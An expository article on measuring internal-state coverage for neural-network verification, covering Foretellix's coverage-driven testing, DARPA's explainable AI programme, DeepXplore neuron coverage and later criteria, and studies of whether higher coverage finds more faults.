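# Explainable AI for internal-state coverage and verification of neural networks

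## What internal-state coverage is and why neural networks lack it

Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) try to give people readable accounts of what machine-learning systems do and why. Verification is the engineering work of finding faults in a system before they do harm. One verification measure is internal-state coverage, the share of a system's distinguishable internal states that a set of tests has reached. Engineers who test chips, and lately vehicles, use measures of this sort to learn what their tests have missed. In 2016 they had no meaningful version of it for neural networks, because a network's internal states are long lists of unlabeled numbers. That August, Yoav Hollander, a verification engineer who writes on the Foretellix blog, suggested that explainable AI might supply something like labels.

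### Testing by coverage

Foretellix's *Verification, coverage and maximization*, an explainer that Hollander posted in December 2016, describes verification as the search for bugs "before they annoy a customer / destroy a project / kill somebody". One method is formal verification, which can prove mathematically that a design obeys a given rule for every possible input. Hollander thinks this is enough on its own only in very limited cases, and he assumes that no realistic system is free of bugs. For everything else, engineers run tests. Tests guarantee nothing about untried inputs, so the practical aim is to find as many important bugs as the budget allows.

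His starting example is a chip's arithmetic unit, which takes two 32-bit numbers and a 2-bit code for add, subtract, multiply or divide. That makes 66 bits of input, and simulating all $2^{66}$ combinations would take many lifetimes. If the engineers can run only a million simulations, choosing the numbers at random wastes most of them. Zero, for example, would probably never come up, and it is just the sort of input that a designer may have handled badly. So the engineers first list the situations that worry them, called buckets: an operand of zero, the largest possible number, a small negative number, and each of these with each operation.

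1. A program generates many scenarios at random, within limits that the engineers set, and runs the system on them, usually in simulation.
2. Automatic checks compare each result with what the system should have done.
3. A counter records which buckets each run fell into.
4. The engineers look for holes, meaning buckets that no run has reached.
5. They write new tests aimed at the holes, fix the bugs that turned up, and go round again.

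This is coverage-driven verification. Foretellix's *Machine Learning for Coverage Maximization* describes it as the leading technique for finding bugs in hardware designs, and one that people were starting to use on autonomous vehicles. Coverage rises, levels off, and rises again when somebody writes better tests. It sometimes drops when engineers find a surprising bug and add a bucket they had missed. Tests should visit each bucket many times with new random values, because a bucket covers a range of cases that may contain bugs and one visit is rarely enough.

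The buckets can be defined by people or extracted from the implementation by software. Functional coverage counts situations that people listed because they matter. UT Austin's *VLSI-1 Class Notes* (2018), lecture slides on chip design, give the example of a serial receiver that must handle four data lengths and three parity settings, which makes twelve combinations to cover in testing. Implementation coverage counts parts of the finished design, such as lines of source code. It takes little effort and is useful, but Hollander points out that it is a fairly weak sign of quality, because tests can run every line of a program that is missing half its functions. Functional coverage would catch that, but it is only as good as its list. In *Navigating The Functional Coverage Black Hole*, Sprott, Marriott and Graham draw on more than a decade of chip projects and call coverage modelling essential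 but "often badly planned and poorly executed".

Some of the situations worth listing are inside the device. Hollander describes a chip with a controller that moves between five states and a buffer that is either full or not full. Engineers who suspect that the two interact will ask for their crossing, which has a bucket for each combination, 5 × 2 = 10 in all. A few of the ten may be hard to reach, because whatever fills the buffer may also make some of the states unlikely. In black-box testing, the tester sees only inputs and outputs, and so cannot define these buckets. Grey-box testing adds a view of some of the internals, which helps even with the arithmetic unit. An engineer who knows that the unit multiplies numbers below 64 with a lookup table and uses a slower method for the rest will add buckets at 63, 64 and 65, where an off-by-one error would occur.

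### An invented example: the pedestrian in the fog

The same applies to a car, here with made-up numbers. A neural network drives in simulation, and engineers run each of three scenarios 100 times: a pedestrian ahead by day, a pedestrian ahead in fog, and a bus with a pedestrian painted on its side. (Hollander mentions the painted pedestrian as the sort of thing one finds when debugging a vehicle.) Suppose also that the engineers can read one internal state of the network, "person ahead", which is either on or off in each run. In practice, engineers can't assume they will be able to read such a state.

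| Scenario | "Person ahead" on | "Person ahead" off |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian by day | 100 runs | 0 runs |
| Pedestrian in fog | 0 runs | 100 runs |
| Pedestrian painted on a bus | 60 runs | 40 runs |

Scenario coverage is 3 of 3. Crossed coverage, which counts combinations of scenario and state, is 4 of 6 because the state was never off by day or on in fog.

Now suppose the car braked in every fog run. Every behavioural check passes, so a black-box tester has no reason to look at fog again. In the crossing, those 100 stops fall in the column where "person ahead" was off. If the readout is right and no other internal state signals a person ahead, the car braked for some other reason, perhaps because it slows for any large grey area. In that case, it might not brake for the same pedestrian in thinner fog.

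The empty cells call for different treatment. Engineers would want the cell for a pedestrian in plain daylight with the state off to stay empty, and verification languages let them declare that such a combination should never occur. The empty fog cell is a coverage hole, so they would try thinner fog and closer pedestrians until the state came on or they were fairly sure that it never does. The bus row has no empty cells, but its runs are split, and engineers would next try to find out what distinguishes the 60 runs from the other 40.

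### Numbers without names

A neural network consists of many small calculating units, called neurons, that sit in layers. Each neuron takes the numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$ coming out of the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant $b$, and passes the sum through a simple function $f$, for instance one that turns negative sums into zero:

$$a = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

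The result $a$ is the neuron's activation for that input. A layer's activations form a vector. During training, an algorithm makes small adjustments to the weights over many examples until the last layer's outputs are mostly right. Ordinary training does not assign meanings to the activations in earlier layers.

Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, have a toy example of how little it takes to lose the thread. A model predicts a flat's rent from its area $x_1$ and its number of bedrooms $x_2$ as $2.1x_1 + 0.6x_2 + 500$. Anybody can read that. Now put two intermediate numbers in the way:

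$$z_1 = 0.4x_1 + 0.8x_2 - 232, \qquad z_2 = 1.4x_1 + 2.8x_2 - 500$$

and let the rent be $0.2z_1 - 0.4z_2 - 125$. Neither $z_1$ nor $z_2$ is the area or the number of bedrooms; each is some of both. Multiplying everything out gives $-0.48x_1 - 0.96x_2 + 28.6$, so in the second model a bigger flat costs less. (Druce and colleagues picked the numbers only as an illustration and do not remark on this, which rather helps their case.) A deep network may have thousands or millions of such intermediate numbers, and because $f$ bends the sums at every layer, nobody can multiply it out into one short formula.

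An engineer could try to count a network's states by treating each neuron as on when its activation is above zero and off otherwise. Even a small layer of 300 neurons then has $2^{300}$ conceivable states, about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Nobody knows which of these patterns are special, or which billions of them all amount to "person ahead". The arithmetic unit also had a huge number of inputs, $2^{66}$, but a modest list of buckets was enough because engineers knew that zero and the largest number were special. Line coverage does not help either, because the code that runs a typical network is a few loops of multiplication and addition, and a single image exercises nearly all of it. The obvious fallback is to count the neurons themselves, treating each one as covered once some test has activated it.

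The pedestrian example requires a concept, meaning a property with a human name, that someone has located in the activations. The simplest tool for this is a probe, a small classifier that engineers train on labeled examples to detect one concept from an activation vector. A probe for "person ahead" could fill in the table above. It would not show whether the driving network uses what the probe detects, which is harder to determine.

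A reader who signed as Gil, commenting on Hollander's Foretellix post *Using Machine Learning to verify Machine Learning?* (14 September 2016), argued that testing any complicated system, not just a neural network, raises the same problems. If the system is a black box, he suggested, engineers can check the test environment instead of its internals. If they have tried every type of car from every angle in particular lighting, they may be confident about those conditions without knowing much about what is inside the system. He also proposed building the learned system in smaller pieces, whose coverage would be easier to measure.

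Hollander granted that black-box testing of a whole system is the same job with machine learning as with ordinary software. But in comma.ai's driving system, which at the time used machine learning for everything from recognising objects to turning the wheel, he pointed out that engineers cannot test each module separately, count its states, look inside when it fails, or reason about what a repair will change. They usually repair a bug by adding the failing situation to the training data and training again, and then need a lot more testing to find out whether they have fixed the whole bug or just that one case. Hollander has the stronger argument on the pedestrian example, because Gil's engineers could truthfully report that they had tested fog while leaving out the interesting fact about it. The suggestion about smaller pieces is different because it would build in some states that engineers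 can count.

### Explanations in place of source code

Hollander's post of 31 August 2016 discussed what a newly announced explainable AI programme from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, could do for people in his field. Because a learned system has no source code worth reading, he suggested that explanations, if they became available, might partly replace it as a "pseudo source code", and he listed four uses for them.

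Monitoring and coverage extraction produced the table of pedestrians. Each run logs whether "person ahead" was on, and the table's counts come from those logs. Partial checking uses the same readout as a test. An engineer writes a rule that the state must be on whenever the simulator has put a pedestrian in the car's path, and 100 fog runs that had passed now fail. In debugging, the readout narrows the search. When the car brakes hard for the painted bus, an engineer can see whether the error was in recognising the scene or in acting on it. Modular verification would test those two parts separately, like the parts of an ordinary program. Hollander qualified this last use with "perhaps", since it requires explanations that are themselves modular.

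He considered more than one way to get the explanations. Engineers could build the driver as two networks, with the first passing the second only descriptions in human terms, such as a person approaching at a given distance, speed and angle. This makes the system much easier to explain, but he thought it would probably also make it much less capable, so people would normally not do it. Engineers could instead leave the driving network unchanged and run a separate scene-recognition model beside it. The September post gives the general form of this idea, which is to train a second machine-learning system, an exporter, only to export human-readable information for verification.

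However, an exporter that observes the road describes the road rather than the driving network. In fog, it might well report a person the network had missed. The table would then show 100 fog runs with "person ahead" on, and the one finding that made the crossing useful would be lost. Hollander recognized this problem and called such output pseudo-explanations, plausible descriptions that may have nothing to do with how the network decided, but he thought they could still be of some use in verification.

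He did not expect machine learning to carry most of the load. The title of the September post is a question, whether one can use machine learning to verify machine learning, and his answer was mostly no. Engineers would still have to define what the system should and should not do, build the scenarios, write the checks and chase the holes. In the comments he called the learned tools "mostly a side show", partly because a verification system that is itself the product of machine learning is hard to understand. That objection applies to the exporter with full force: somebody has to verify it too. (He also warned readers that he was no expert in machine learning. He came back to the subject in 2025 and 2026.)

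Internal-state coverage measures how many of the states that engineers can tell apart the tests have reached. When a network's internals are readable, "coverage" can also mean how much of the network's computation a readable description accounts for, which is better called explanation completeness. Either can be high while the other is low. With a single probe for "person ahead", enough tests might fill all six cells of the table while the probe accounted for only a small part of what the network computes. A complete description of the network, meanwhile, would not improve coverage if every test took place at noon.

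### What DARPA asked for and what it got

DARPA planned its explainable AI programme in 2015 and the research ran from 2017 to 2021, according to the website of XAITK, the toolkit that came out of the programme. The programme was intended for end users rather than verification engineers. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), the slides DARPA used to brief prospective bidders on 11 August, describes the target user as someone who depends on a system's decisions and needs to understand the reasons for them, such as an analyst sifting video or an operator sending drones on missions. This user should understand why the system did one thing and not another, when it would fail and when to trust it.

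By 2019, eleven teams were building explainable systems, and Gunning and Aha sorted the work into three strategies in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. Deep explanation means changing neural networks so that they learn more explainable features, or training a second deep network to generate explanations, possibly without identifying the original network's features. This second approach is the same as Hollander's exporter, including its pseudo-explanations. The interpretable-models strategy uses techniques with a more readable structure from the start. Model induction means inferring an approximate, explainable model of a finished system by experimenting on it from outside.

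Model induction works on any system, but it explains the system by mapping it onto a simpler model. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018), a survey of the field, notes that such an explanation inherently differs from the way the system operates. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) makes the same criticism of LIME, a widely used model induction tool, and of explainable AI in general, arguing that such tools blur correlation and causation and can highlight variables with no statistical relationship to the outcome.

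DARPA judged explanations by how they help human users. Gunning and Aha remark that measuring a model's explainability automatically would be convenient, but hold that explanations must be tested in psychological experiments on users' satisfaction, understanding, task performance and trust. In their table of measures, users rate the completeness of an explanation. Such ratings are a reasonable way to find out whether an analyst feels well informed, but they don't measure what share of the network the explanation leaves out.

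*Explainable AI (XAI)*, a July 2021 slide deck by Turek, a later manager of the programme, reports user studies with 12,700 participants, about 1,900 of them supervised. People preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of interpreting them could get in the way. Explanations were most helpful when the system was wrong and particularly valuable in edge cases, which is encouraging for testing. One method, which checks whether a classifier is relying on the same kind of evidence as in training, raised accuracy on a set of bird photographs from 82.3% to 85.0%. Another tool helped people spot classifiers in which an attacker had planted a hidden trigger. The slides list testers and developers among the users of explanations, but none of the reported results measures coverage.

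According to DARPA's programme page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the final delivery would be a library of software modules. The programme delivered it as a toolkit, with a searchable repository of the teams' contributions and a common software framework. Kitware (2024), a computer-vision company, has since announced a $2.2 million contract to continue work on this toolkit and another one under a Pentagon programme for AI testing, which brings the work closer to Hollander's field.

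Two of the eleven teams did work that a verification engineer would recognise. Oregon State University aimed its project at acceptance testing. Its researchers trained an explanation network for each decision-making network and had experts describe the small set of features it produced. They later had people examine an AI system using an after-action review, the military's procedure for going over a finished mission. Oregon State University reports that these participants found far more bugs, and found them more consistently. The other team, led by Charles River Analytics, searched a network's internals for user-defined concepts, then inserted or removed those concepts to see how the output changed. Gunning and Aha mention that the team demonstrated this on pedestrian detection. This is about as close as the programme came to the table in the fog example, and it also tests whether the internal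 state affects the output.

Druce and colleagues on the Charles River team also found a bug by accident. They had trained an agent to play Amidar, an Atari game in which the player covers a board while avoiding enemies. The agent played about as well as a person and would dodge into a side street at the last moment. The team wanted explanations of the form "it turned west to avoid the enemy, and would have gone straight on if the enemy had not been there", but could not get sensible ones. After much debugging, they began to suspect the agent rather than the explanation software. They tried removing enemies, marking parts of the board as already visited, and moving the player elsewhere, and the score plummeted each time. The agent had memorised good moves for the situations it usually met and had learned no general rule about enemies. This had not shown up in its scores in the ordinary game,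 and the team investigated only because the explanations kept making no sense.

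## Counting active neurons

Aviation engineers have long had to show how much of their software's internals their tests reach. DO-178C, the guidance document that regulators accept as a basis for approving aircraft software, ties how much structural coverage (the avionics name for implementation coverage) is required to the harm a failure could do. Tests must at least run every statement in software whose failure would be serious but not catastrophic. If a failure could bring the aircraft down, they must also achieve modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires showing that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself.

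Here is how that works for an invented rule, "brake if there is an obstacle and the car is either fast or close":

| Test | Obstacle | Fast | Close | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the obstacle, and the result changes with it. The same is true of tests 1 and 3 for speed, and of tests 3 and 4 for distance. These four tests are enough, whereas trying every combination would take eight. With ten conditions, about 11 tests are enough, compared with 1,024 for every combination.

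DO-178C also requires engineers to derive their tests from the requirements before they measure which code those tests reach. If no test reaches a statement, either somebody forgot a test or a requirement, or the statement should not be in the code.

Very little of this works for a neural network. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, ran ten randomly chosen inputs through each of fifteen networks, and the ten inputs executed 100% of the code every time. Engineers could treat each neuron as a condition that is on or off, but no requirement corresponds to an individual neuron, so if no test activates it, they cannot tell which test is missing. Standards outside aviation did not help either. Zhang and Li (2019), in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, reviewed 83 papers on the subject and judged IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related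 electronics, inapplicable to such networks because it does not recommend AI techniques.

### The DeepXplore count

Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead of lines. A neuron counts as covered if its activation goes above a threshold $t$ in at least one test. For a set of tests $T$ and a network with neurons $N$, neuron coverage is

$$\text{NCov}(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \text{out}(n,x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|}$$

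The formula printed in the paper requires every test to activate the neuron, but the text makes clear that one test is enough. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) likens this measure to statement coverage, which counts the program statements that at least one test has executed.

Take a network with four neurons and two tests, again with made-up numbers:

| Test | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
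|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

At a threshold of 0.5, test A activates neurons 1 and 4, and test B activates neurons 1 and 3, so coverage is 3/4. With the same network and tests but a threshold of 0.15, test B also activates neuron 2, and coverage is 4/4.

When layers have different activation ranges, Pei and colleagues first rescale each layer's activations to lie between 0 and 1. If the four neurons make up one layer, neuron 2's activation in test B becomes $(0.2-0.1)/(0.8-0.1) \approx 0.14$, and coverage at a threshold of 0.15 drops back to 3/4. After rescaling, whether a neuron counts as active also depends on the other neurons in its layer. The paper uses thresholds of 0, 0.25 and 0.75 in different experiments.

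The choice of threshold matters just as much in real networks. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) ran 5,000 texts through the 2023 language model Llama-2. Neuron coverage was 0.966 at a threshold of 0.25, 0.603 at 0.5 and 0.371 at 0.75.

Zero is the least arbitrary threshold, since a neuron that outputs zero has no influence on the next layer. But with a threshold of zero, it takes very little testing to reach full coverage. DeepXplore started from only 12 road images and reached 100% coverage of three driving networks, excluding their fully connected layers, where some neurons were very hard to activate. Variations of 12 images are not enough testing to put a car on the road. In the fog example, the daylight and painted-bus runs might well activate every neuron between them, in which case the 100 fog runs would not increase the count.

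Neuron activity carries some information about what the network is doing. In a digit-recognising network with 268 neurons, each image activated about 84. On average, two images of the same digit shared 74.2 active neurons, and two images of different digits shared 45.9. This is evidence only that a test set with more kinds of digit will tend to have higher neuron coverage. Pei and colleagues take it as evidence for a stronger claim, that neuron coverage estimates how many of the network's learned rules the tests have exercised.

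### Searching for disagreement

Besides measuring coverage, DeepXplore looks for wrong outputs. Labeling road images by hand is slow, so it compares several networks that different people trained for the same task. If one network steers left and the others steer right, at least one of them is probably wrong.

The search starts from a seed image that all the networks put in the same class $c$. The program picks one network $j$ to separate from the rest and one neuron $n$ that no test has activated yet. It then adjusts the image $x$ in small steps to increase

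$$\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] \;+\; \lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

where $F_k(x)[c]$ is the probability that network $k$ assigns to class $c$, and $f_n(x)$ is the activation of neuron $n$. The first term keeps the other networks at their original answer, the middle one pushes network $j$ away from it, and the last one pushes the idle neuron towards its threshold. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance. Because a network is a differentiable function, the program can calculate which change to each pixel will raise the total fastest. It also restricts the changes to plausible ones, such as darkening the whole picture or covering small patches as dirt on a lens would.

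From 2,000 seed inputs, this method found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements for each network. One driving network correctly turned left on a photograph but turned right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version of it.

Pei and colleagues also ran the search on digits with the coverage term switched off, which shows how much of this success was due to coverage:

| Run | Disagreements found, term off | Disagreements found, term on | Neuron coverage, off | Neuron coverage, on |
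|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 871 | 776 | 69.4% | 70.6% |
| 2 | 789 | 680 | 66.7% | 67.8% |
| 3 | 734 | 658 | 68.9% | 70.2% |

Pursuing coverage reduced the number of disagreements found by 10% to 14%. The paper argues that this number is a poor measure, because one fault can produce any number of near-identical images, and that the coverage term made the images more diverse. The point about counting is reasonable, but the paper measures diversity by how much the pixel values differ from the seed image, and a larger change to an image doesn't necessarily reveal a different fault.

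### Finer counts

Later criteria try to get more out of the activations than on or off. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, used each neuron's range during training, from its lowest activation to its highest. Multi-section coverage cuts that range into $k$ equal sections $S^n_1, \dots, S^n_k$ and counts the sections that some test has landed in:

$$\text{KMNC}(T) = \frac{\sum_{n \in N} |\{i : \text{out}(n,x) \in S^n_i \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{k\,|N|}$$

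Boundary coverage counts departures from the training range. If $U$ is the set of neurons that some test has pushed above their highest training value, and $L$ the set that some test has pushed below their lowest, then

$$\text{NBC}(T) = \frac{|U| + |L|}{2\,|N|}$$

A variant called strong neuron activation coverage uses only the upper side, $|U|/|N|$.

Suppose all four neurons in the small example ranged from 0 to 1 in training, and divide each range into $k = 4$ sections. Tests A and B reach one section each for neurons 1 and 2, and two sections each for neurons 3 and 4, so multi-section coverage is 6/16. Boundary coverage is zero. If neuron 1 had never gone above 0.85 in training, test A's 0.9 would raise boundary coverage to 1/8. Boundary coverage is closer to what a tester wants to know, because it picks out internal values that the training data never produced. Multi-section coverage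 still depends on an arbitrary choice of $k$. Ren and colleagues' texts covered 0.989 of Llama-2's sections with $k=10$ and 0.875 with $k=100$.

Sun, Huang and colleagues, in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, adapted MC/DC. They proposed four criteria, of which sign-sign coverage is the simplest. Take a neuron $a$ in one layer and a neuron $b$ in the next. Two tests $x$ and $y$ cover the pair if

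$$\text{sgn}\,a(x) \neq \text{sgn}\,a(y), \qquad \text{sgn}\,b(x) \neq \text{sgn}\,b(y),$$

and every other neuron in $a$'s layer keeps its sign. The score is the share of such pairs that the tests have covered. Tests that Sun and colleagues generated this way exposed misbehaviour in networks for handwritten digits and for photographs.

However, sign-sign coverage does not show, as MC/DC does, that one condition changed the outcome by itself. Between tests A and B, only neuron 3 goes from zero to positive. If a neuron $b$ in the next layer also switches, the tests cover the pair of neuron 3 and $b$. But neuron 4 also fell from 0.7 to 0.1, which may be what switched $b$. In the braking rule, the other conditions stay exactly the same while one changes, but here only the signs of the other neurons stay the same.

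Sign-sign coverage also requires comparing tests two at a time, and Ren and colleagues left it out of their study of language models because it takes too much computation. For smaller networks, *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) provides a tool that computes the neuron counts and the MC/DC version. The tool has been tried on image classifiers and on TaxiNet, a network for guiding aircraft as they taxi.

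Surprise adequacy drops the counting of parts and measures how far a test's activation vector $\mathbf{a}(x)$ lies from those of the training data. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes the idea as wanting tests that surprise a network given its training. One version estimates a probability density $\hat f$ from the training vectors and scores a test as $-\log \hat f(\mathbf{a}(x))$, which is large when few training vectors are nearby. Another version is a ratio of distances:

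$$\text{DSA}(x) = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{a}(x) - \mathbf{a}(x_a) \rVert}{\lVert \mathbf{a}(x_a) - \mathbf{a}(x_b) \rVert}$$

Here $x_a$ is the nearest training example to $x$ in the class the network has chosen for $x$, and $x_b$ is the nearest training example to $x_a$ in any other class. If a foggy picture lies 1.8 from $x_a$, and $x_a$ lies 1.2 from $x_b$, the score is 1.5. The picture is further from $x_a$ than $x_a$ is from the nearest example in another class, so it is worth checking. Surprise coverage divides the range of scores from zero to an upper limit into buckets and counts the buckets that contain at least one test. Engineers have to choose the limit, so they still face the problem of setting a threshold.

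Yuan and colleagues proposed a criterion in 2023, Neural Coverage (NLC), that has no threshold. It looks at how the neurons in a layer vary together over the whole set of tests. For each layer it adds up the absolute covariances,

$$\sum_i \sum_j |\text{cov}(n_i, n_j)|,$$

and then sums over the layers. Tests A and B give 0.49. Now add a third test exactly halfway between them, (0.85, 0.15, 0.3, 0.4). The sum falls to 0.33, because the average spread is smaller. An engineer could get the old score back by deleting the new test.

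Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object to NLC because a coverage score should never fall when tests are added and should not depend on their order. When Ren and colleagues expanded the original 5,000 texts with others that Llama-2 misclassified, NLC fell from 0.180 to between 0.162 and 0.177. A variant that skips any test that would lower the score avoids this, but its result depends on the order of the tests.

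### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

Most experiments on whether coverage criteria respond to faults use adversarial examples as the faults. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, in a way that should not matter, so that the network gets it wrong. Early studies reported that adding such examples to a test set raised coverage, and interpreted this as evidence that the criteria respond to faults. But almost any new input can raise coverage, including one that the network handles correctly.

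*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), a short paper with preliminary experiments, makes a related argument about searches like DeepXplore's. Adversarial examples appeared throughout the finely divided space that the criteria define, while natural images occupied very little of it. A search that tries to fool a network while raising coverage will therefore succeed almost anywhere in that space, probably because it is trying to fool the network rather than because it raises coverage. DeepXplore's results are consistent with this, since its search found more disagreements when it ignored coverage.

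Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested the effect of coverage more directly. They added a term that rewards more varied neuron activity to two well-known attack algorithms, so they could compare the same attack with more or less pressure to raise coverage. In most configurations, tests with higher coverage found fewer defects, had less natural-looking inputs and produced outputs bunched in fewer classes. The loss of naturalness matters most for a car, because the easiest way to activate an idle neuron may be a pattern that no camera will ever record.

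*Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) compared coverage-guided generation with attacks that follow the gradient towards an error. The coverage-guided method was worse both at finding defects and at making networks more robust through retraining. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports the same conclusion from a replication that added a larger model and a dataset of higher-resolution images.

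Pei and colleagues had reported that retraining on 100 of DeepXplore's images improved accuracy by 1 to 3 percentage points more than retraining on random or adversarial ones. These results are compatible. DeepXplore chooses images on which networks disagree and labels them by majority vote, so retraining on them gives a network information from the others, which may explain the gain.

The replication also produced a result in favour of coverage. Training a network to resist gradient-based attacks did not repair the defects that coverage-guided search had uncovered, so the attacks and the search probably find partly different faults. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) gives a similarly limited defence, concluding that neuron counts and surprise measures complement each other and that each has practical uses. Even with these findings,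 a coverage percentage is not a good estimate of how many faults remain, although a manager would be tempted to read it as one.

### Language models

Nearly all of this work used image classifiers, but Ren and colleagues applied seven criteria to language models, including BERT, T5 and Llama-2. The largest model has 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Ren and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over all the words of a text, so a strong response to one word in a long film review barely changes the neuron's average.

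Their experiment on faults had a control that the early studies lacked. As well as altered texts that changed a model's answer, they made similarly altered texts that did not. For instance, when a model had to judge whether two questions were equivalent, misspelling "How" as "Htow" didn't affect its answer, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" changed it.

For models of Llama-2's type, adding the harmless texts raised boundary coverage by 0.216, and adding the harmful ones raised it by 0.221. Averaged over all criteria and model types, harmful texts raised coverage by about 0.3 percentage points more than harmless ones (the paper gives both 0.28% and 0.32%). The clearest exception to this small difference was plain neuron coverage at the strict threshold of 0.75 on the Llama-2 type, where harmful texts added 0.041 and harmless ones 0.019. Even there, an engineer who saw coverage rise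 could not tell which kind of text had caused it.

The criteria did better at detecting repetitive tests. Ren and colleagues built a repetitive set of 5,000 texts by making small changes to a few of the 5,000 originals. Llama-2's boundary coverage was 0.450 for the original set and 0.263 for the repetitive one. In 26 of 33 comparisons on classification tasks, the scores ranked three sets of tests in the order the researchers expected. They did so in 30 of 33 when the sets differed in how many classes they covered. The first group of comparisons uses a design from the NLC study, and Kim and colleagues list the ordering it assumes as one of the threats to that study's validity. Still, a score like this could help an engineer notice that thousands of motorway runs are nearly identical.

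The last experiment used coverage to guide a search. Starting from 1,000 texts, a program made random changes such as swapping in synonyms, and kept a changed text for further changes if it raised coverage. Each version of the search produced 10,000 texts:

| Guidance | Texts that changed the model's answer |
|---|---|
| None | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 |
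| All three together | 2,045 |

The 15 extra failures from neuron coverage could easily be chance. The combined search found 29% more failures than random changes did, for about four and a half minutes of extra computing, which looks worthwhile. But this gain may arise because a guided search changes some texts repeatedly, so they drift further from the originals. That would also fit with neuron coverage adding so little, since it is near its maximum at low thresholds and seldom rises enough for the search to keep a text and change it again.

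### Faults of omission

All these experiments concern faults in something the network has learned to do. Hollander praised DeepXplore as important in a 2017 Foretellix post, *DeepXplore and new ideas for verifying ML systems*, and its authors thank him in their paper. His main objection was that neuron coverage is implementation coverage, so it cannot reveal what the network has never learned. If developers never train a driving network on left-hand traffic, on two cars reaching a stop sign together, or on people painted on buses, the tests may activate every neuron of a very buggy system.

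The authors replied that they completely agreed, and that full neuron coverage guarantees nothing about all possible bugs. They were considering extending the definition to paths through several neurons. This does not really answer the objection, because training also builds the paths through the network. It also takes a lot of computation, since the number of paths grows exponentially with their length.

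Comparing networks can reveal a gap in training data only if at least one of the networks was trained on the missing situation. Pei and colleagues thought it unlikely that independently trained networks would all make the same mistake. Hollander doubted this, partly because competitors seldom share their networks and partly because none of them may have thought of a tsunami. Hollander's argument is stronger, because independent training protects against errors that arise by chance during training, but developers who collect data on similar roads will leave out the same things. The search has a similar limit because it only makes small changes to existing images. Darkening a photograph, for example, cannot move the traffic to the other side of the road. Surprise adequacy would probably give a picture of left-hand traffic a high score, but someone would first have to think of including one.

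Hollander's remedy was to keep the neuron count and add functional coverage, which checks, for example, whether the car has made an unprotected left turn in the rain. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl similarly argue in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks* that measures tied to a network's structure give more assurance when combined with measures independent of it. In their assurance guidance, *Verification of the learned model*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson also define complete testing as both exercising the model and covering its input domain. They add that for a car, robustness to changes in the weather is more meaningful than robustness to changes in image contrast.

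He also suggested a way to improve the count. If a driving network had one neuron for "dog on the road" and another for "car on the road", engineers could cover each neuron on and off, combinations of the two, and sequences such as a car and then a dog. This would still be implementation coverage, but people could understand what the tests had missed. He called this "simplifying wildly", and Pei and colleagues warn in a footnote that one cannot always match a neuron to a particular object.

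## Naming internal features and counting those

Some networks do contain neurons like the ones in Hollander's example. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) mentions a neuron that detects table lamps in a network trained to classify places, and another that detects bicycle wheels in a network trained to classify objects. But many concepts correspond to a combination of neurons rather than a single one. To count named states, engineers can match neurons to labeled images, train a probe for each concept, or learn a large dictionary of features and name the entries afterwards.

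### Matching neurons to labeled images

Network Dissection takes a trained image network and Broden, a collection of pictures in which people have marked the pixels that belong to each concept. The concepts include objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. An image network runs copies of the same neuron at many positions in the picture, so each neuron produces a map of activations. The program compares these maps with the human markings:

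1. For each neuron $k$, it finds the threshold $T_k$ that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the collection.
2. It enlarges each map to the size of the picture and marks the area $M_k(x)$ where the neuron is above its threshold.
3. It compares that area with the area $L_c(x)$ that people marked as concept $c$, adding up over all the pictures:

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

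4. It gives the neuron the name of the best-scoring concept, provided the score is above 0.04.

A score of 0.04 requires little overlap, since two areas of equal size reach it when they share about 8% of their pixels. A low threshold makes some sense because the marked area is always about 0.5% of the positions. If a concept fills 5% of the collection, even a perfect detector can't score much above 0.1. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold changes how many neurons get names but not how networks rank.

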